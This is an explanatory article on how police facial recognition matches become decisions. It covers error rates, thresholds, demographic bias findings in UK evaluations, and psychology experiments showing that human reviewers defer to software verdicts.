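# Human-machine interaction testing in police facial recognition

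## From a facial recognition match to a police decision

Police use facial recognition software to compare a picture of someone's face with stored pictures of known people, either to identify that person or to find someone who is wanted. The software produces a possible match, which means only that the two pictures are similar by its measure. People then compare the pictures themselves and decide whether to accept the match, whether to approach the person or open an inquiry, and whether to make an arrest. A human-machine interaction test measures these decisions and their results as well as the software's output, while a test of the software alone stops at the possible match.

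### How the software compares two faces

The software first finds the face in an image, then converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. In current systems, the numbers are produced by a neural network, a program that learns from many example pictures which features help to tell people apart. Noyes and Hill, in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, mention a training set of 4.7 million images of 672,000 people, and explain that the network needs several varied pictures of each person to cope with changes in lighting and viewpoint. Each algorithm has its own kind of template. A force that switches algorithms has to regenerate every template from the original photographs, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), a section of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales.

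The similarity score is a single number that measures how close two templates are. One common method treats each template as an arrow and measures the angle between the two. Police systems in the UK set their cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score can be mistaken for a probability, but 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the pictures show the same person. The meaning of a score depends on the algorithm that produced it. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, worked with four commercial algorithms and had to translate each one's scores into error rates before they could compare them. The chance that a match is right also depends on how likely it was, before the search, that this person was on the list, and the score does not include that.

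Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gave 0.6 as the threshold for some live police systems in April 2026. One way to set it is to decide what share of wrong matches is tolerable, then find the score that gives that share on a large set of pictures of people whose identities are known. A higher threshold reduces wrong matches but increases misses. In an example from Noyes and Hill, a system that wrongly matches 10% of different-person pairs misses 13% of same-person pairs. Cutting wrong matches to 1% raises misses to 30%, and at 0.1% the system misses 53%. Modern algorithms do far better than this on good photographs, but the trade-off remains.

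### Counting the software's errors

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly reports as a match. A police search makes thousands of comparisons, so its chance of producing at least one false match is much higher than this rate. For example, if the false match rate is one in a million and the watchlist (the set of faces a live system looks for) has 10,000 faces, the chance that a passer-by who is not on the list matches somebody on it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent.

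For searches, two other measures are more useful. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the database or watchlist that still return a match. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who *are* in it that return the right person. For live systems, British police call these the false alert rate and the true recognition rate. In the College of Policing's examples, the true recognition rate is 90% if the system picks out nine of ten people on the watchlist, and the false alert rate is 0.1% if one in every thousand people who pass the camera sets off an alert without being on the watchlist.

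Suppose 10,000 people walk past such a system and ten of them are on the watchlist. It produces nine correct alerts and about ten false ones, and people have to sort out which are which. More than half of the alerts are wrong, even though the false alert rate is only 0.1%, because almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, report a far better ratio.

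### The three police uses

In **live facial recognition**, cameras scan passers-by and software compares each face with the watchlist. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it as of March 2026, according to POST. A senior officer, usually a superintendent or above, authorises the deployment. Before it starts, officers put together the watchlist and the force picks the threshold. The camera supplies the probe image, the picture that the software compares with the watchlist, so no officer chooses it. When the software raises an alert, an operator and an engaging officer look at the two pictures. In the College's scheme, the engaging officer decides whether to approach, with the operator's help as needed, so checking the match and acting on it are not fully separate jobs. An approach leads to a conversation and perhaps an arrest.

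**Retrospective facial recognition** starts after the event, with an image of an unknown person from a security camera, a doorbell or a phone. It is the older and more widespread practice. Every force in England and Wales uses it, and UK law enforcement bodies make more than 300,000 search requests a year, according to *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, from the trade news site Biometric Update. Police usually search the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records.

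In police searches, people choose the probe image, and their choice affects the result because the software works poorly on blurred or distorted pictures. Some have also edited the images. A watchdog found that the New York Police Department's software included a paintbrush tool that went beyond what department policy allowed, and officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*.

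The search returns a candidate list of the most similar faces in ranked order. Noyes and Hill cite a system in South Wales that returned 200. A system that always returns a fixed number of faces will fill its list whether or not the right person is in the database. A trained operator has to decide whether any of them is the person in the probe image. In figures from the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *joint assurance review* of retrospective facial search, 81 of 4,006 searches, about 2%, gave a positive match or a lead. This suggests that the right person is very often not on the list, though the other 98% would also include any searches where the operator passed over the right face.

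If the operator accepts a candidate, the name goes to an investigator, though in New York department policy puts a second reviewer and a supervisor in between. The investigator also looks at the pictures, and is then supposed to seek corroboration, meaning evidence linking the person to the offence that does not derive from the match. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a press release from HMICFRS, the inspectorate for forces in England and Wales, requires this for any potential match. A second officer's agreement after looking at the same two faces does not count as corroboration. The decision to arrest should come after these steps.

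**Operator-initiated facial recognition** lets one officer take the probe image, check the match and act on it in a single encounter. The officer photographs a person, usually with a phone, because the person cannot or will not give a name, or because the officer doubts the name given. South Wales and Gwent police already use it. The Metropolitan Police began a six-month pilot with 100 officers on 17 November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*. The London system returns only the highest-ranked match above a set threshold, and the officer assesses it. The order also differs, because the officer approaches the person before the search, so the person is already there to answer questions or produce a bank card.

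### What happens to a false match, and to a right one

In a live deployment, a false match by the software leads to a wrongful stop only if someone accepts it (a *false acceptance*) and an officer then acts on it. An arrest requires a further decision. The College of Policing calls a wrong alert a *false alert* if the operator dismisses it from the pictures, with no contact with the person, and a *confirmed false alert* if officers approach someone and find that it is the wrong person. Some false matches get through every stage. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* describes a live alert that led officers to stop the wrong man in London and a retrospective match that led to a wrongful arrest in Southampton.

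The opposite mistake, a *false rejection*, is much harder to see. The software finds the right person but the operator decides that the faces differ, so the wanted person walks on or the investigator hears that the search found nothing. This leads to no complaint or court case, and it may not even be recorded as the operator's error. The College's definition of a false alert includes any alert that the operator dismisses, so a correct match that the operator wrongly dismisses counts as the software's mistake. Noyes and Hill make the same criticism of the few published reports on police systems, which often treat the operator's verdict as the truth even though people are known to be bad at the task.

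One way around this is to use people whose identity the testers already know. Police sometimes put their own staff on a special watchlist and send them through the crowd to measure how often the software picks them out. Testers could use the same method to measure how often operators then let them go.

### Measuring the person who checks

An operator who accepts 80% of correct matches may be good at comparing faces, or she may say yes to nearly everything. To tell which, we also need to know how often she accepts incorrect matches. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, uses both rates to separate *sensitivity* (d′) from *criterion* (c). Sensitivity is how well a person can tell whether two faces belong to the same person, and criterion is how ready they are to say "same".

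Let H be the share of right matches that the person accepts and F the share of wrong matches that the person accepts. F is then the false acceptance rate, and 1 − H the false rejection rate. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume that every pair of faces gives the viewer some impression of likeness, stronger on average for same-person pairs, and that the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of pair. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the peaks, and it is zero when the person cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart. Criterion (c), the human counterpart of the software's threshold, is how strong an impression must be for the person to say "same", measured from the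 midpoint between the peaks. The person is reluctant to say "same" when c is positive and ready to say it when c is negative.

In a study by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers accepted 67% of right matches and, in the easiest of three groups of wrong matches, 8.5% of the wrong ones. Since z(0.67) is 0.44 and z(0.085) is −1.37, d′ is 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81, and c is −(0.44 − 1.37)/2 = 0.465 (the paper has 0.46, from unrounded rates). So these people could tell the pairs apart fairly well and leaned towards answering "different". If their sensitivity stayed at 1.81 but their criterion moved to zero, they would accept 82% of the right matches and 18% of the wrong ones. A supervisor who tells operators to stop missing people may cause this shift without making anyone better at comparing faces. Some researchers instead report the *area under the curve*, which sums up performance over many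 positions of the criterion; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

At these rates, operators like the volunteers would accept about six of the nine right alerts in the crowd of 10,000 and about one of the ten wrong ones. The human check would remove nearly all the wrong alerts, but it would also reduce the share of watchlisted people whom the system finds from 90% to about 60%. With the hardest group of wrong matches in the same experiment, where volunteers accepted 21%, about two wrong alerts would get through. These figures are not a forecast for a real deployment, because the volunteers were not police officers, looked at passport-style photographs, and did not know what the software had concluded. Still, the software's error rates alone are not enough to work out those of the whole system.

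### How well people match unfamiliar faces

Most people are good at recognising friends and family but less accurate at matching the faces of strangers. Carragher and Hancock (2026) note in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* that average accuracy on many laboratory tests of unfamiliar face matching falls between 60% and 90%, even though participants see both pictures together, the pictures are generally of high quality, and there is often no time limit. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier work and reports that error rates of 10% to 20% are common even among people who match faces professionally, in ideal conditions. Poor images, old photographs, time pressure and faces of another race reduce accuracy further, and most of these conditions are common in police work.

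The same person can judge the same pair of faces differently from one day to the next. Carragher and Hancock describe an earlier experiment in which participants judged the same 200 pairs on three consecutive days. Participants got about 90% right each day, but only 75% to 80% of the pairs right on all three days, because they made different mistakes each time.

Accuracy also varies widely between individuals, including police officers, from near chance to nearly perfect. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, analysed 270 Berlin officers who had completed a full set of eight tests. They found that 68 met a laboratory standard for "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good with faces. The officers had volunteered, so the proportion in the force as a whole is surely far lower. As a group, the 68 did better on tests built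 from authentic police images, but the laboratory tests were much less reliable at predicting which individual officers would do well.

Training courses lasting hours or days improve face-matching accuracy by around 6% or not at all, according to Carragher and Hancock's summary, although some highly trained specialists do outperform novices. Police operators also rarely judge faces without a prior suggestion, because the software has already presented them as a possible match. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) found that people who saw a simulated system's answer before giving their own were more accurate than they had been unaided, but on average less accurate than the system alone.

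## What tests of the software alone measure

Most error rates that police and suppliers quote for facial recognition come from tests without a human operator. These tests help a force choose a system and set its threshold, but they do not measure whether operators catch the system's mistakes.

### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Biometrics specialists recognise three kinds of test. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a brief for legislators from a centre at New York University's law school, explains them by comparison with a racing car. A *technology test* runs the algorithm on a stored collection of images, as engineers test an engine by itself. A *scenario test* tries a whole system in a laboratory that imitates a particular use, usually with recruited volunteers, like a test drive on a track. An *operational test* measures the system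 as an agency uses it, with that agency's images, database, settings and staff, like the race itself.

Technology tests have no operator and operational tests, in this sense, must include one, but scenario tests are less clear-cut. The car comparison includes a driver, but the brief's own example is a 2020 test, sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, of how face masks affected systems that verify travellers' identities. Error rates with masks were higher, on average, for people with darker skin. This was a useful warning to suppliers, but the test didn't measure the judgement of anyone checking the results. A force told that a product has passed a scenario test should therefore ask whether anybody in the test had to accept or reject a match.

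ISO/IEC 19795 is the international series of standards for testing biometric systems. Part 1 covers principles and a framework, and Part 2 covers methods for technology and scenario tests. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, followed both parts in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) and classed the work as a technology evaluation. Following the standards is a good sign that the testers counted errors properly, but it does not mean that an operator took part. The Policing Project knew of no agreed protocol for operational tests by police agencies when it wrote its brief.

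### How often the software finds the right face

The best-known technology tests come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It runs algorithms from many suppliers on its own private image collections and compares their accuracy and speed. In its one-to-many evaluation, each algorithm searches for a face in a database, as in a police search. When testers hold false positives at 0.3%, the 16 leading algorithms miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find, according to the publication Policing Insight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors in NIST's evaluations at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions.

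The Policing Project notes that the best algorithm made seven times as many errors on images of roughly webcam quality as on high-quality images. Most of NIST's probe images are much better than the surveillance stills that police often search. A police force can use NIST's ranking to rule out weak algorithms, but it shouldn't expect the best algorithm's listed error rate when it searches a picture from a shop's security camera.

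Buyers also need to check that a supplier's claims match the benchmark. The officer who authorises live facial recognition deployments in Essex wrote the *Equality impact assessment* for them (Jennings, 2026). It records the supplier Corsight's claim that US government tests in 2022 found its algorithms to be among the least biased. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight cited.

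British tests have used pictures closer to those used in police work. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC system that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces then used. To test retrospective searches, he ran about 4,000 probe images of some 400 volunteers against a database of about 178,000 faces, mostly police custody photographs. The software ranked the right person first every time, and did the same with the phone pictures used to simulate operator-initiated searches.

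This is a best case because the probe images were portraits, selfies and snapshots of willing people, taken around the same time as the reference photographs. The test also left out searches for people who were not in the database, in which an operator has to reject every candidate.

Mansfield also found that no threshold could separate all the right matches from all the wrong ones. The highest score between two different people, apart from a pair of identical twins, was 0.653, and in 13 searches the right person scored below that. The twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, which is typical of two pictures of the same person. So people still have to make some hard decisions, even with an excellent algorithm. Mansfield suggested that operators could receive perhaps ten candidates instead of 200, but his study didn't include operators, so it couldn't show whether they would choose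 better from the shorter list.

For live recognition, Mansfield sent volunteers through the crowd during five police deployments in London and Cardiff in July and August 2022. Most were extras from acting agencies and some were police cadets. They were not on the police watchlist, but he later replayed the recorded video to the software with a test watchlist that included them. To count false alerts, he removed the volunteers' photographs from the list and checked whether the software matched them to anybody else. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised volunteers on 89% of their walks past the cameras, and the estimated false positive identification rate was 0.017% for a watchlist of 10,000. Earlier tests of older NEC software had found rates of about 72% and 0.1%, with smaller watchlists.

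The National Physical Laboratory replayed the same video, covering 401 volunteers and 3,988 walks, to the Corsight software that Essex Police use. Trade press articles, such as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, reported a true positive identification rate of 89% and a false positive identification rate of 0.017%. Both figures are in the laboratory's report, but the second is an estimate. The test used a watchlist of about 180,000 faces, far larger than police use, and produced seven false alerts, a rate of 0.17%. The laboratory divided this rate by ten to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 18,000.

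Dividing by ten is reasonable because, when false alerts are rare, a tenth of the faces gives about a tenth of the chance of one. But the 0.17% rate is based on only seven alerts from three people, and its standard error is 0.13 percentage points, about three-quarters of the rate. The averages for each demographic group also imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven alerts, on about half of her walks. Mansfield similarly had a volunteer whose pictures scored above 0.6 against five different strangers. The average false alert rate can understate the risk for people like these. If someone's lookalike is on the watchlist, they may set off an alert whenever they pass a camera, and the operator then has to decide each time whether officers stop them.

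### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

Software tests are well suited to finding demographic differences, because the testers know who everyone is and can give every group the same task. They can also try settings that police would avoid in the street. For Corsight's system, the National Physical Laboratory reported these results with the 180,000-face watchlist:

| Threshold | Right person found | False alerts, everyone | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, white people |
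|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Differences in false alerts between groups were statistically significant at settings of 50 and below, but not at 55. A significant difference is one so large that chance alone would rarely produce it. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are not significant or are too small to matter in use, so it judged the system equitable at 55. But with only seven alerts at that setting, the test could hardly have detected a difference. The result is better evidence that false alerts are rare at 55 than that they fall equally on all groups.

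The false match rate also depends on the size of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50, the estimated rate for Black women is 0.267% with 18,000 faces on the list, above the limit of one in 1,000 that the College of Policing suggests for most deployments. With 1,800 faces it is 0.027%, which the laboratory considered acceptable. Mansfield had also found that the NEC software falsely matched Black volunteers significantly more often at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, but not at 0.6.

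Biometric Update reported that Essex Police once planned to set their threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false matches equitable. However, the advice to do so came from the test of NEC's software, not from any test of Corsight's.

Retrospective searches raise the same concern. In December 2025 the government published the laboratory's test of the Cognitec algorithm on the Police National Database. Police had raised the algorithm's threshold and then lowered it again. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec evaluation reports that the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the test database. But in "a limited set of circumstances", it was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. The summary does not name the groups or give the size of the difference.

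The Home Office had already bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and planned to try it in operation in early 2026. Its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia evaluation says the algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant demographic variation, but again gives no figures.

In the meantime, the Home Office relied on people to deal with the bias. Police reissued their training and guidance on checking matches. The department says these safeguards reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person, and they may well do so, but the summary doesn't report how many wrong candidates operators and investigators reject, or whether they reject them equally often for every group. If operators find wrong matches harder to spot in the groups that the software gets wrong most often, their check could increase the bias.

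### Two tests of one system in Essex

Essex Police also commissioned a University of Cambridge study, published in March 2026. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans during deployments in Chelmsford. Biometric Update reported that the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory had found 89% at the same threshold. Both studies found few false matches.

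Two tests of the same product gave results nearly 40 points apart. The *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) of the Essex Centre for Data Analytics (ecda) record the members' suggestion that the force bring both teams together to work out why. The designs of the two studies suggest some reasons, although these are inferences.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that the studies tested different things. The laboratory tested Corsight's algorithm on recordings from other forces' own cameras in London and Cardiff, whereas the Cambridge team tested the equipment that Essex Police used on the street. A badly placed camera, poor light or a slow connection in Chelmsford would lower only the Cambridge figure. Conditions affected the laboratory's results too, which ranged from 84% to 93% across its five recorded deployments. All five days were sunny, but even the worst result was far above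 Cambridge's 51%, so ordinary variation between busy streets probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The laboratory's volunteers were also easy to recognise. Its watchlist photographs were high-quality portraits without glasses, taken on the same day as the video, whereas pictures on a real watchlist may be several years old. The volunteers were also told to walk through the area the cameras covered without looking down at their phones. If the actors in Chelmsford had older photographs or turned their faces away more often, the system would have missed more of them. Later changes to the software are a less likely cause because, according to the committee's minutes, the supplier adjusted it after both analyses.

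An operator can reject a false alert but cannot catch a wanted person the software misses, because she sees only the people it flags. If the lower figure, from Cambridge, is closer to what happens on the street, operators never get to assess about half of the wanted people who pass the cameras.

Both studies found that the software was best at recognising Black men. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, it recognised them on 94% of their walks, compared with 86% for white men. The advantage for Black participants was statistically significant in the Cambridge team's study but not in the laboratory's.

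One reason may be that differences between groups show up more clearly when the software misses many people. Suppose the scores for correct matches form a bell curve in each of two groups, and one group's scores are higher by 0.3 standard deviations. If the threshold lets about half of the correct matches pass, the groups' recognition rates will be about 56% and 44%. If it lets about 89% pass, the rates will be about 92% and 86%, and a study of the same size could easily miss this smaller difference.

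The choice of statistical test matters too. The laboratory compared all six combinations of ethnicity and gender at once and found that chance could well explain the variation (p = 0.15). A rough calculation from its standard errors puts the gap between Black men and white men at about three times the gap's own standard error, which would normally count as significant. That calculation exaggerates the evidence, because these two groups were chosen as the most extreme after the results were known. The laboratory also had more Black volunteers on the day with the best recognition rate, which would widen the gap. Still, its result is compatible with a real difference like the one the Cambridge team reported.

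For people on a police watchlist, a higher recognition rate means a higher chance of being stopped. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender walking past the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if he was Black.

The Cambridge study also found a possible disparity in false matches. Four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with one in four participants, and the researchers thought this was unlikely to be chance alone. If each misidentification were independent and equally likely to fall on any participant, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six people are too few to be sure. But Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force's public account of the two studies, claims that neither found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the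 Cambridge result. The claim fits the laboratory's findings at 55 but not those at 50 and below.

Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, had told the force that a threshold of 51 would identify 1.7% more people but add 0.23% to the false alarms, and that this was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23% figure is so large that it must come from the test with 180,000 faces. On a watchlist of 18,000, the increase would be about a tenth of that, or roughly one extra false alert for every 4,300 people who pass. Whether the lower threshold would be worthwhile depends largely on how many of the extra false alerts the operators would catch, which the laboratory's test could not measure.

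### Whether a good algorithm and a human check are enough

Supporters of police facial recognition often argue that operational tests are unnecessary because NIST has tested the algorithm and an officer checks its results. This argument has some merit because, if the software is seldom wrong and a trained person looks at every match, a mistake has to get past both before it harms anyone. A force also cannot test every combination of camera, crowd and officer before it starts using the software. Some supporters add, as Policing Insight does, that people make far more mistakes than the software on the same task, which supports using the software but also gives reason to doubt that people will correct its mistakes.

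The Policing Project calls the argument "appealing but wrong". Its first objection is that NIST does not test algorithms on the images and databases a particular agency uses. The second is that a reviewer may make the results worse, because people have difficulty comparing strangers' faces and may also trust the machine's answer too readily. The Policing Project argues that nobody can assume police reviewers help without measuring their effect. Its objections don't prove that reviewers do more harm than good, and it doesn't claim that they do. It would therefore keep NIST's tests as a minimum standard for buying a system, and require every agency that uses one to carry out operational tests or submit to independent ones.

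The algorithm and the officer are likely to make mistakes on the same faces, which is a further problem with counting them as two separate safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often more accurate than people and errs on difficult cases, which the people checking may be unable to correct. A search through thousands of faces tends to pick out the stranger who looks most like the person in the probe image. An operator who can easily tell two randomly chosen faces apart may still accept that stranger as a match, so multiplying the software's error rate by the operator's average error rate underestimates how often both will be wrong.

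Software with the same measured error rate can lead to very different numbers of wrongly accepted alerts, depending on its operators. On one day in the laboratory's video, about 24,000 people passed the cameras on Oxford Street. At a threshold of 55 and with a watchlist of 18,000, Corsight's software would produce about four false alerts that day, based on an estimated rate of one per 5,700 people. If operators did as well as the volunteers studied by Edakoth and colleagues, they would wrongly accept between one alert every three days and nearly one a day, depending on how hard the wrong matches were. Operators who trusted every alert would accept all four.

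## Experiments on checking a single match

Psychologists test how well people check a match by showing them two faces and asking whether they belong to the same person. In some experiments people see only the faces, and in others they also see a result of "same" or "different" that appears to come from facial recognition software. An operator may accept a wrong match because the faces are alike or because the software has already matched them, so both kinds of experiment are needed.

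### Catching the software's mistakes without its verdict

Edakoth and colleagues used pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had confused, whereas standard face-matching tests often use pairs chosen because people find them hard. They ran four algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people, making nearly nine million comparisons in all. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These thresholds define three bands of scores. Pairs of strangers in the loosest band are similar enough to pass the one-in-1,000 threshold but not the one-in-10,000 threshold, while those in the strictest band pass the one-in-100,000 threshold but not the one-in-a-million threshold.

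From each band, the researchers took each algorithm's three highest-scoring pairs of strangers, leaving out twins. They added the three lowest-scoring pairs of the same person that still passed the strictest threshold. Each algorithm therefore had its own set of 12 pairs, with nine wrong matches and three right ones. The 801 reviewers were untrained volunteers who each judged one set on a tablet. They had no time limit, though most finished within ten minutes. They answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

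The false acceptance rates given earlier, 8.5% and 21%, came from the loosest and strictest bands. The published sensitivity and criterion values imply about 10% for the middle band, so most of the rise came between the middle and strictest bands. Sensitivity fell from 1.81 in the loosest band to 1.70 in the middle band and 1.24 in the strictest. The criterion also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18, which Edakoth and colleagues interpret as reviewers becoming more willing to say "same". This is doubtful, because pairs from all three bands were mixed in random order and reviewers didn't know which band a pair came from. The same correct matches were also used for all three bands, so any rise in false acceptances automatically lowers both sensitivity and the criterion. The simpler explanation is that the strangers paired in the stricter bands looked more alike.

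In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained people's detection of false matches fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting, where the false matches were hardest to spot. Acceptance of false matches more than doubled, but the figures don't support the statement in the paper's discussion that detection rates "dropped by more than half". A stricter threshold also produces far fewer false matches, so a larger share getting past reviewers does not mean a larger number.

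Reviewers did worse on the correct matches, accepting only 67%. Every correct match had a higher score than every incorrect one, so each algorithm could have sorted its own 12 pairs perfectly with a suitable threshold. However, these were the hardest correct matches available, and reviewers may have noticed that most pairs showed two different people and become more inclined to answer "different". An operator would probably accept more than 67% of ordinary correct matches in photographs this good.

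The four algorithms were about equally accurate, missing at most 1% of true matches at every threshold, but people caught some algorithms' mistakes more easily than others'. These are the shares of false matches that reviewers accepted, worked back from the sensitivity and criterion for each algorithm:

| Algorithm | Loosest band | Middle band | Strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
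| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

In the strictest band, reviewers accepted significantly more of the false matches from B and C than of those from A and D. Two products with the same benchmark score could therefore differ in how hard their false matches are for operators to spot, and a force that compares only benchmark scores would miss this. However, each figure in the table comes from only three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each set, so the figures are precise for those pairs, but one or two pairs of unusually similar strangers could account for much of the gap. The experiment is good evidence that algorithms can differ in this way, but weak evidence about which of these four is best.

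### A verdict and little time to look

Unlike the reviewers in that experiment, police operators know what the software has concluded. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) studied people who received an automated verdict after only a short look at the faces.

The 129 participants, US residents recruited online, each judged whether the two faces in 78 pairs belonged to the same person. Half the pairs showed different people. The faces appeared for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave their own answer, saw the system's answer, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system would be right 92.3% of the time. The system was a simulation based on a real algorithm. The algorithm had classified all 78 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed its answer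 on six pairs whose scores were near its threshold.

Participants were right on 65.3% of pairs before they saw the system's verdict and 78.9% afterwards. The verdict helped most when they had only two seconds to look, and it nearly closed the accuracy gap between the time limits. Final accuracy was 77.6% with two seconds, 79.3% with five and 79.8% with ten. People also changed their answers more often after a two-second look (17.7% of pairs) than after ten seconds (14.8%). Hua and colleagues point out that first answers were worse after a short look, so participants disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more to correct. The extra changes therefore may not mean that time pressure made people trust the system more.

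Wrong verdicts from the system led people to give up correct answers. On the pairs it misjudged, the number of correct answers fell by 44% with a two-second limit, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. The drop was not significantly larger under more time pressure, but the experiment included only two wrong verdicts at each time limit, so it could easily have missed a difference.

This seems to happen because participants deferred to the system when they were unsure and had little sense of when it was wrong. When their first answer was a guess, they switched to the system's answer on 33% of the pairs it got wrong and 30% of the pairs it got right. When they had said "definitely", they switched on 7% of pairs in both cases.

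The effect of time is less well established than the effect of the verdict. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Participants also couldn't look at the pictures again after learning the verdict, whereas an operator with both pictures on a screen can.

### How a verdict changes the judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information, which in face matching is the faces themselves, contradicts it. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments on this bias at the University of Kent, each with 30 students. The students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed two different people. Every pair carried a label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". The researchers chose the labels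 themselves instead of using software, making 60% right and 20% wrong and leaving 20% unresolved.

In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels, but students still correctly rejected more strangers labelled "different" (69%) than strangers labelled "same" (61%). The effect was larger in the second experiment, where students had to check each pair carefully because some labels would be wrong, which is close to what police forces ask of operators. Students correctly rejected 69% of strangers with an unresolved label. A correct label barely raised this, to 70%, but a wrong label lowered it to 48%.

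In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann first built up the students' trust in the labels. The first two-thirds of the task had no wrong labels, and for part of it students learned after each answer whether they had been right. When wrong labels appeared, accuracy on strangers was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. The result is worrying for an operator who has seen a long run of correct alerts, but it is based on very little data, since each student saw just one pair of strangers with a wrong label in that part of the task.

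Fysh and Bindemann's results left open whether labels draw people's attention away from the faces or change how much likeness people require. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, designed an experiment that could distinguish these explanations. They gave 12 pairs of faces on paper to 376 volunteers in Maryland, and analysed the answers of the 343 who had passed a check with celebrity faces. One group saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, presented as the decision of a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels were right only half the time.

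Volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of pairs showing different people with no label, 25% with the label "same" and 17% with the label "different". Their sensitivity, or ability to tell matches from non-matches, did not change significantly (1.39 with no label, 1.24 with "same" and 1.38 with "different"). Their criterion, or how much likeness they required, shifted significantly, from 0.05 with "same" to 0.27 with "different". So the label "same" made people accept a match on less likeness, with no clear sign that it made them worse at telling faces apart. If so, telling operators to look harder may not help much.

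The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an earlier opinion. A force that adds a second reviewer can expect the same problem if that reviewer knows what the first one decided.

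Compared with having no verdict, a wrong "same" raised false acceptances by 6 percentage points in Howard and colleagues' experiment and by 21 in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment. The Kent students knew that most labels were right, so they had reason to follow them, and they rarely saw photos of two different people. Police operators also have good reason to think that their software is usually right, so the larger effect may be the more relevant one, although it comes from a small group of students.

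### Why people with software do worse than the software alone

Following good advice should improve people's judgements, even if the advice is sometimes wrong. To test this, researchers first need to measure how well people do without help. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments that did this on UK residents recruited online, with 45 to 55 people in most groups. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84. In each set, half the pairs showed two different people. During the second set, some participants saw "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different" alongside the faces, while a control group got no help. As in the time-pressure experiment, a real algorithm had judged every pair correctly, and the researchers reversed some of its verdicts.

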